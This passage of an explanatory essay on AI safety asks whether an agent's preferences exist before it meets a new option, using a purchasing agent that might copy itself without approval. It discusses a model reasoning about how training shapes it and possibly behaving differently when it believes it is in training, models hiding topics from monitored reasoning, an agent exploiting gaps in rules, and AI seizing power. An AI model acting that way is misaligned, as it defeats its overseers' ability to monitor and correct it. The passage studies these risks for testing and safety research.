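All four models became more consistent, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. But the last row fell by only 7 points, while the total fell by nearly 18. Most of the improvement came from models giving the same answer to each question more often across runs. With more reasoning, a model more reliably chose the same gamble and more reliably priced the same gamble higher, but the gamble it chose was still often not the one it priced higher. Someone who looked only at the choices would have seen the runs converge and might have concluded that reasoning had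 uncovered a ranking.

The experimenter offers several explanations for the pattern. Asking the models to choose between gambles may draw attention to the chance of winning, while asking them to price the gambles may draw attention to the size of the prize. The models may sample different ways of answering, each internally coherent, much as an agent may settle into different characters in different runs. They may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments. Testing them on unfamiliar kinds of gamble would help to check this last explanation.

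It is also unclear what the higher setting changed. On average the models wrote about ten times as much visible text (452 tokens compared with 47), but Gemini improved even though its visible answers got slightly shorter. A provider's reasoning setting may alter several things at once. Models were rarely inconsistent on the eight check pairs, so they could evidently compare gambles when they didn't have to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize. Results on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders were similarly mixed, since reasoning made some models more orderly and one less so.

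A developer can look for the same reversal in the purchasing agent. She asks it in some conversations whether it would start copies to save 20%, and in others how large a saving would justify starting them. If it refuses to start them for 20% but says 10% would be enough, its ranking depends on which question she asked, even if it reasoned carefully about both.

### Values in short answers and long ones

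Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared models' short decisions with their long answers on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman with a terminal illness should announce it on social media. Announcing it reflects values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet reflects privacy and independence. They used a model's short decisions to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. They then had the model write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those it considered most important, and used the order of the arguments to estimate how strongly it favoured the same values.

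In five families of small models, the two sets of values were barely related. With ten arguments, the correlations were about 0.2 or lower. Post-training generally raised them a little. Limited tests on two models of about 70 billion parameters gave even lower correlations.

Nair and Wang also sampled ten long answers per prompt and compared the values inferred from each. These correlated at only about 0.4 at best, so sampling noise explains part of the mismatch, but not all of it. If two sets of long answers correlate at 0.4, noise in the long answers alone would limit their correlation with short decisions to √0.4, or about 0.63, well above 0.2.

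The models were listing arguments on both sides rather than deliberating in order to decide, and a model may put an argument first because it is the obvious one to mention. None of the main models was a reasoning model either. So although the result looks like evidence that writing at length creates preferences, the safer conclusion is that a developer shouldn't use an essay the purchasing agent writes about copying to infer what it will do about copying.

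### Turning scattered preferences into a principle

Reflection might also give an agent a preference about copying by giving it a general rule. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. He compares this to a scientific theory bringing earlier findings under one explanation. A utilitarian does something similar when she treats honesty and kindness as ways of promoting well-being.

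Suppose the purchasing agent asks before it books flights and doesn't delete files or email customers unless someone tells it to. It might reflect on these habits and conclude that it should act only with permission. That principle covers copying, just as a catch-all rule against unlisted actions would.

But the same habits also fit other principles, such as avoiding anything the firm can't easily undo. An agent that settled on this principle might start copies without asking, because they are easy to shut down. A principle can also overrule some of the habits that led to it. An agent that came to care only about reversibility might stop asking before it books refundable flights.

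So systematization can support either account. If the agent reaches the same principle in nearly every run, its scattered preferences and taste for simplicity had already determined what it would think of copying. If the principle varies between runs, the agent had no settled view. A principle worked out in one conversation disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves it to a memory or further training reinforces it. Ngo is concerned about principles that last, which he thinks could give AI systems broad goals that nobody intended.

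### When the reasoning turns to training

Deliberation can also bring in considerations that the developer never put in the question. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later training. In some transcripts it reasons that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely, or considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and nobody was trying to elicit this reasoning.

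A purchasing agent that reasoned like this would be comparing different options from the ones on offer, because it would be weighing a cheaper order against a lasting change in its own behaviour rather than against a missing approval. It might decline to start copies when it believed it was in training, then start them in ordinary use, where the choice wouldn't change its later behaviour.

GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen such reasoning in its own models by the end of capabilities training. In some scenarios it was so convoluted that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

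Considerations this rare are easy to miss. If one comes up in 1% of runs, a developer who reads 20 runs has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Considerations about testing can be much more common. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

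Even when a thought about training appears in the text, its effect on the choice can be unclear. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that a negotiation is part of its training. It writes that buying from the list, which it thinks its developers expect, will keep training from changing its values. It then dismisses this thought but buys from the list anyway.

A developer who reads the transcript can't tell why the agent bought from the list. It may have acted on the thought it had dismissed, or it may have bought for some other reason, in which case the written argument had little to do with the choice.

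### Reasoning that follows the choice

Several teams have tried to read a model's decision from its activations before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two small reasoning models requests and software tools, and fitted probes to predict whether the models would use a tool. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the best probe scored a random case of tool use higher than a random case without it more than 90% of the time.

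The researchers then steered the models towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest settings, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a steering vector from an unrelated task changed none. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. Models that switched to using a tool often invented facts or user wishes to justify it.

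Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied models that adopt a hinted answer and then argue for it without mentioning the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning began predicted this behaviour as accurately as another language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards. Gilg and colleagues likewise found that Gemma had largely settled simple choices between tasks before it wrote its first word. If the purchasing agent works the same way, its pages about copying may defend a choice it had already made.

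How early the answer is readable depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on yes-or-no questions. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
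| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to read in advance where reasoning helped most. A choice about copying could resemble the cases at either end of the table. If the agent has a firm rule about permission, it can judge copying as quickly as it judges bad manners. If it has to weigh savings, approval and computing power for the first time, it may reach its judgment while writing out its reasoning.

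An early answer isn't always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading arguments, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, although it hadn't needed reasoning to get them right. They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a case in which reasoning transforms the choice. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up or stay silent:

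| | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| With reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |

When the model reasoned, probes could detect its decision only after the reasoning had begun. Mendi and Bent also warn that such probes can pick up clues from the text and can look accurate just because one answer is much more common than the other.

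All of these probes are limited when the option is new, because a model's activations before the first word of reasoning depend only on the prompt. If the developer runs one prompt about copying 100 times, those activations and the probe's estimate are the same every time. The probe might correctly estimate that the agent will choose copying in half of its runs, but it can't identify which half, because the runs don't differ until the agent starts writing.

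Probes perform well in these studies by distinguishing between prompts, most of which have a fairly clear answer. The studies do not show whether reasoning creates the preference in close cases, where a preference is most likely to be missing.

However, a model can still reason when its written reasoning is switched off. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only those that would take about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pre-training, so the ability will probably keep growing.

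As models become able to deliberate more without writing it down, a comparison between choices made with and without written reasoning becomes a comparison between visible and hidden deliberation. If the two choices agree, the agent may have had the preference beforehand, or it may have formed it silently while reading the prompt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that let people oversee models as weakening. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A consideration's absence from the written reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't affect the choice.

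### A protocol for the purchasing agent

The developer can still find out whether the written reasoning affects the choice, and at what point. She begins with at least 100 runs without reasoning and 100 with it, using several wordings that all state the saving, the missing approval and the extra computing power. If nearly all of the runs with reasoning end in the same choice, she has good evidence that the answer was settled in advance for that condition.

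If they split, she takes the first hundred words of 20 runs, discards and replaces any that already announce a decision, and has the agent continue each opening 20 times. This lets her divide the variation in its choices into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of the *p*ᵢ + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations of opening *i* that end in copying, and *p̄* is the share overall. The variance of the *p*ᵢ measures variation between runs that began differently. The other term measures variation within runs that began alike. Three agents might give these results:

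| Share choosing copying after each opening | Overall | Between openings | Within openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% after every opening | 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 90% after ten openings, 10% after the other ten | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% after every opening | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent in the top row preferred the list all along. The agent in the middle row forms its preference in the first hundred words, and that preference depends on what those words happen to be. With only 20 continuations per opening, chance alone would produce a variation between openings of about 0.01 for the agent in the bottom row, so she should ignore differences of that size.

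For the agent in the bottom row, the researcher repeats the procedure with longer openings of the agent's reasoning. If the agent starts to choose one option more often than the other when it continues from the halfway point, the preference forms there. If it still chooses each equally often when it continues from complete reasoning, deliberation has left it without a ranking. The researcher can then improve one option slightly to test whether the agent values the two equally or has no preference that compares them.

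Sampled openings differ in more than which fact they mention first. To isolate the effect of order, she writes pairs of openings that contain the same two sentences, one about the saving and one about the missing approval, in opposite orders. Customers can't write into the reasoning of many commercial models, but she can swap the facts in the prompt instead. A shift from 10% to 90% copying would mean that the order decides whether the agent copies, while a shift from 4% to 6% would mean that the agent weighs both facts in much the same way whichever comes first.

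She should also check whether the content of the reasoning affects the choice, or only its presence. Deleting the reasoning isn't a fair test, because Mendi and Bent found that this can switch a model into a different way of answering, so they compared a model's full reasoning with a shortened version and with neutral filler. If the purchasing agent makes the same choice after filler as after its own argument, it probably made the choice before the argument. In that case, she can learn more from what the agent does under different wordings than from the reasons it gives.

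## What each answer implies for goals that appear with new capability

If a firm guesses wrongly about whether its purchasing agent will start copies, it loses some machine time and perhaps a supplier. A far more capable system might one day have the option of taking control from the people who run it, and the results of a wrong guess about that could be permanent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't tell beforehand what such a system will want. In the economist Robin Hanson's paraphrase, from his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), someone can know how evolution or training shaped a mind and still know little about what it will want in other circumstances.

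### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky illustrates this with ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* explains that, in his example, aliens who had studied human evolution could work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. They might then predict that people would like bear fat with honey and salt flakes, which supplies all three, but they would have no reason to predict ice cream in particular.

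An online supplement to the book, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, points out that most of what people eat today would have been an extreme option for their ancestors. It argues that a superintelligent AI would likewise face extreme options constantly, including some it had invented itself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't find it reassuring that current systems misbehave mainly in unusual situations.

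The ice cream example fits the dispositional account quite well. People who had never seen ice cream already had the nervous systems that would make them like it, so the preference arguably existed even though the aliens couldn't work it out. In a 2026 comment on a repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder argues that the aliens could have predicted it. He says that in each of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a mechanism that evolved to detect something useful responds to a new thing that closely resembles it. That explains why people like ice cream, but not why they would choose it over bear fat with honey. A developer might likewise predict that the purchasing agent will favor anything that lowers the price, without knowing whether it would rather start copies or form a buying club with other firms' agents.

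A preference can be determinate and still be unpredictable in practice, so on either account developers may fail to predict the goals that appear with new capability. On the dispositional account, the system already has the preference, but developers lack the means to detect it. On the constructed-preference account, the preference does not yet exist when developers test for it.

One technical version of the worry does assume a settled preference. The supplement quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a system optimising an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme. If each copy saves the firm a little and the purchasing agent gives no weight to machine time, its objective favours running as many copies as the machines can handle. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that works out afresh what it wants at each encounter, because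 such an agent has no fixed objective.

### Why developers can't run the decisive test

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as a testing problem. The direct way to find out whether a system will turn down a chance to take control is to give it one, but if it accepts, the developers may not get a second try. They therefore have to train and test it where a bad choice would do no lasting harm, and then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where it could take control. Carlsmith doesn't think this is always difficult. He is quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one.

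Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change of circumstances to matter more. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement, they imagine someone considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country, who first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up. He would have quite different options if he commanded an army.

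A developer could instead try to convince the system that a fake opportunity is real. Carlsmith sees some value in this but doesn't rely on it, since a capable system may notice. Some opportunities are also much harder to fake than to recognise, such as those that depend on a lot of new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't worry about a system weak enough to be fooled. They also think hearing about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail.

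The difference between a fake opportunity and a real one is especially problematic on the constructed-preference account. If the agent already has a preference, a fake opportunity should reveal it as long as the agent believes the fake. If the preference forms on contact, even a fake that the agent fully believes could produce a different preference from a real opportunity, because the details of the encounter help to shape it.

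A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that two situations can differ but still be alike in the respects that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair objection to treating every difference as fatal, but someone still has to know which respects matter. A person who doesn't know that mains voltage matters will fail the first time they use an American hairdryer in Australia.

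### Carlsmith's partial disagreement

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives that training happened to reward. He also accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers need a system that follows instructions and rejects options for seizing power, not one whose goals they would trust it to pursue that hard. He thinks this refusal to seize power can tolerate more error.

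Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat than like producing the most cat-like image possible. A program can recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Small differences would matter much more if it had to produce the most cat-like image, because it would search for whatever best fits its own concept. Similarly, a system might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in a few odd cases. Those cases need not be the ones in which lying would help it take control.

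He also objects that wanting power to some degree isn't enough to make a system try to seize it. The system may dislike the necessary means, fear failure, or be nearly as happy with an option that its developers allow. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligent system could take over so easily that even a slight reason to do so would be enough. That assumption may not hold for the less powerful systems that come first.

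Carlsmith concedes that a system pursuing a distant goal under a rule has an incentive to find routes the rule doesn't cover. The purchasing agent, for example, might class copies as bargaining to avoid a rule about spending. A reader of the essay argues that training for results will make such rules superficial, so a clever enough system will plan around them. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power.

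On his argument, a system doesn't need determinate preferences over everything it might ever do. It could form most of its preferences on the spot and still be safe, provided that it reliably recognises one class of options as off limits and refuses them. The purchasing agent, for example, must treat unapproved copies as forbidden however they come up, but it hardly matters here whether it prefers one permitted way of buying paper to another.

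### The case that construction weakens the worry

If the purchasing agent has no preference about copying until it encounters the option, it has no such preference to hide before then. It also has no reason to behave well in tests so that it can start copies later, because it can't plan towards an option it has never imagined. The developer still has some influence over the preference when it forms, because she can write the tool's description and decide when the agent first reads it.

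Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes systems that would fit this picture. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents because they push towards an outcome in familiar circumstances but don't seek it in unfamiliar ones. The dispute over goal realism is partly about whether trained networks resemble them.

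Taking control would also presumably require many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent decides anew at each one, with a 50% chance of continuing, it finishes about once in a million attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of finishing even once is about 1%.

The reply is that an agent can plan for an option without imagining it specifically. A general wish for more computing power is enough to make it welcome any tool that might provide some and behave well until it gets one. An agent that turns its scattered habits into a broad principle could acquire such a wish without any training on copying.

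The 20 steps also depend on one another, because a language model's earlier actions remain in its context. If the agent has only a 0.1% chance of starting the plan, but then a 99% chance of continuing at each of the remaining 19 steps, it finishes in about 0.08% of encounters, and almost certainly at least once in 10,000 encounters. The developer's influence over the context also fades as the agent works, because suppliers' messages and the agent's own notes make up more and more of it.

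Some evidence suggests that models' failures become less consistent on longer tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions and tasks many times, usually at least 30. They then split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error from making the same mistake every time, and variance is error from answering differently from run to run. For a choice that is either harmful or not, let *p* be the share of runs in which the system chooses harm. The average squared error is *p*, of which *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so variance makes up a share of 1 − *p*. That share is zero for a system that always chooses harm and 99.9% for one that does so once in a thousand runs.

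Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Long answers were also less consistent than short answers to the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. The Qwen3 models' errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but none of the clear results showed this on hard ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

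Consistency across repeated runs is only indirect evidence about preferences. A model that gives five different answers to a hard physics question probably doesn't know the answer, which reveals little about what it wants. The method can also classify a context-dependent preference as bias. If the purchasing agent always starts copies of itself with one tool manual and never does with another, repeated runs with either manual will look perfectly consistent, even though the agent's choice depends on the manual.

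### The case that construction strengthens the worry

Suppose that the day before the upgrade, a developer questions the purchasing agent, reads its activations and finds no leaning towards copying. On the dispositional account, this is reassuring if her methods are good. On the constructed-preference account, she can't detect a preference that doesn't exist yet, so her result could be accurate and still not bear on what the agent will want a week later, when it is halfway through a difficult negotiation and copies would save 40%.

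If an AI system has no determinate preference about an option until it represents that option, a system powerful enough to take control might form its preference about doing so only when it gets the chance. The stakes would then be at their highest, and developers could not have rehearsed the situation. Nobody would have deceived them, and they would not have missed a warning, because the preference would not have existed earlier.

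If the agent has no preference about copying, a developer can still sample many contexts and estimate how often it will choose copying. If its choice depends on stable attitudes to approval, savings and computing power, she can measure those too, and focus on options where they conflict. Such an agent has no motive to behave differently in tests, so the rates she measures should be more trustworthy than those of an agent that is hiding a preference until it can act on it. She can also have a person approve the choice when it comes up, which works whatever the agent wants.

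An estimated rate applies only to contexts like those the evaluator sampled, and she can't safely test a very capable system in contexts where it could take control. Requiring human approval works only while the system can't bypass it.

Construction thus removes the danger that a system will secretly plan for a specific option, but it also removes the chance to catch the preference early. That is probably a good trade for the purchasing agent, since the firm can cancel an order and stop the copies. It is a much worse trade for a system that could take control, because a low rate of bad choices helps little if one of them can't be undone.

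### One bad system in a thousand, or one bad choice in a thousand

A simple calculation shows the difference. In one case, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a system with a settled harmful preference, which it acts on every time. In the other, every system has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful choice at each encounter, independently of the rest. For a given system, the results are:

| Encounters | Any harmful choice, if the preference is settled | Any harmful choice, if each encounter carries the risk | Expected harmful choices in either case |
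|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% | 10 |

The percentages for a risk at each encounter come from 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of encounters. The expected numbers agree because a settled preference leads to 10,000 harmful choices in one case out of a thousand and none in the rest, while the risk at each encounter usually leads to between 4 and 17.

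Those averages assume that nobody responds to a harmful choice. If the firm withdraws the agent after the first one, the average number of harmful choices over 10,000 encounters is 0.001 with a settled preference and about one with a risk at each encounter. If a single harmful choice is irreversible, the relevant comparison is between a 0.1% chance of any harmful choice and near certainty, not between the equal averages in the last column.

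The two cases also call for different amounts of testing. One realistic trial is enough to expose a settled preference, unless the agent recognises the trial as a test. If the agent has an independent 90% chance of recognising and passing each trial, 20 trials will expose the preference 88% of the time. If it recognises every trial, the chance that the developer has a bad system stays at 0.1% however many trials she runs.

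If the risk of a harmful choice is 0.1% at each encounter, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trials will include none. She needs 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To be 95% confident that 10,000 real encounters carry less than a 1% chance of any harm, she would need about three million trials with no harmful choices. Those trials would have to cover the same mix of contexts as real use.

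### What shared weights and contexts change

Many AI systems are copies of one another, so neither case is quite realistic. If 1,000 firms each trained their own purchasing agent with a 0.1% chance of a settled harmful preference, there would be a 63% chance that at least one agent was harmful, and if any were, it would probably be only one or two. If all the firms used the same weights, there would be a 99.9% chance that every agent was fine and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 were harmful. The expected number of harmful agents is one either way, but a thousand acting at once could do damage that no single agent could, particularly if they cooperated.

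Encounters share contexts as well. Suppose that the wording of the prompt decides the purchasing agent's choice completely, and that one wording in a thousand leads it to start harmful copies every time. How risky 10,000 encounters are then depends on how many different wordings they involve:

| Different wordings | Chance of any harmful choice | Harmful choices caused by each bad wording |
|---|---|---|
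| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1 |

The expected number is ten in every row. With a single wording, an agent that constructs its preference from the context looks exactly like one with a settled preference. A firm that uses the same prompt everywhere therefore makes harm less likely, but more widespread if it occurs.

If the wording decides the choice, the developer would learn no more from testing one wording 3,000 times than from testing it once. With 50 wordings, she could test each once and find every bad one. Her results would become incomplete as soon as a supplier sent the agent a message unlike any she had tried.

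An agent's memory can let one encounter influence later ones. If the purchasing agent starts copies once and writes in its notes that they worked well, it becomes more likely to start them again, and so does any other agent that reads the notes. A preference that began as a chance result in one negotiation could then spread through the firm and become as settled as one that came from training.

### New tools and new weights

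The firm's upgrade could give the purchasing agent new abilities by connecting a tool or by retraining the model. Carlsmith treats connecting a tool as safer. He expects gains in capability to change a system's psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options do. He compares adding a tool to giving a kind, honest person the chance to kill you and steal your money. Retraining for greater capability is more like giving that person an untested drug that raises intelligence before giving them the same chance.

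Giving an agent a new tool doesn't change its weights. If the developer described the option of copying to the agent in 5,000 tests last month and the agent refused every time, those results still hold for those contexts. But the agent will now encounter different contexts, in which it reads the real manual, sees copies succeed, and perhaps takes the option more seriously because it works.

Retraining changes the dispositions themselves, so the developer has to test again under either account. On one account, retraining may replace a preference that the old agent had, and on the other, it may change how the new agent will construct one. Even training on an unrelated task may matter, as it did for the models trained on insecure code.

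Some upgrades fall between these. Longer memory, more time to reason, and communication between copies leave the weights unchanged but let the agent reach contexts it could not reach before, many of which it writes itself. A developer who checks only for changes to the weights would miss these new contexts.

Carlsmith advises increasing a system's capability only when it would have no dangerous options either before or after the increase. Developers would then test the improved system thoroughly before giving it such options. For the purchasing agent, they would retrain the model with the copying tool disconnected, test it, and then connect the tool.

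Developers could also practise on other new options. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train an AI not to press a button that gives it more computing power. They have never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and want to know whether it will leave the button alone when it does. They can also keep fans of several other teams out of the training, then check whether the AI behaves well with them. Similarly, the purchasing agent's developer could train it to decline unapproved resources, such as extra machines or a colleague's login, and leave a few kinds out of training to test it on later. If the agent declines those under every wording, she has fair evidence that it will decline copies.

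Carlsmith warns that gaining real power may be unlike any change that developers can practise for. Yudkowsky and Soares press this point hardest for systems that improve themselves or build successors, because applying lessons from the old mind to the new one then depends on an untested theory of how minds change. Carlsmith answers that a safe system should refuse to improve itself without permission. Developers can test the system that has to refuse, because it is the one at the start of the process, not the superintelligence that might result. This answer works for unauthorised self-improvement, but developers who retrain their own systems every few months still have to rely each time on lessons from the old system holding for the new one.

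### What to do under each verdict

If the preference already exists, developers can hope to correct it before the upgrade, which they can't do under the other three verdicts. But if they retrain the agent until their detector no longer finds a harmful preference, they may have taught the agent to hide it. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes training against a detector from using one only to check the result, which he thinks is much less likely to produce concealment.

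If a preference forms when the agent first encounters an option, the developers have a chance to influence it beforehand. They can train the agent on similar options so that it already has a settled view when it encounters copying, or at least decide how it will first learn of copying.

A stable gap in an agent's preferences leaves the choice to habit or chance, so it is harmless only if both options are acceptable. Developers may still want a gap between certain options, such as earlier and later shutdown. An agent with no preference at all is best treated like an unreliable part. Developers can measure how often it fails, but they should put the safeguard elsewhere.

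| Verdict | Testing | Inspection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference already exists | A few realistic trials can reveal it, unless the agent recognises tests | Can find it before the upgrade | Correct a harmful preference, then check with a method not used in training |
| Stable gap in preferences | Improve one option in steps to see where the gap closes | Look for habits that decide the choice in place of a ranking | Teach a safe default, or keep a gap that developers created on purpose |
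| The preference forms on contact | Use thousands of trials in many contexts to estimate how often the agent chooses harm | A clean result beforehand proves little, so inspect at the moment of choice | Train on similar options before the upgrade and control the first encounter |
| No preference | Measure how the choice varies with wording, even after the agent has used the option | Expect no stable value for the option | Try to teach a consistent rule, and meanwhile require approval that the agent can't bypass |
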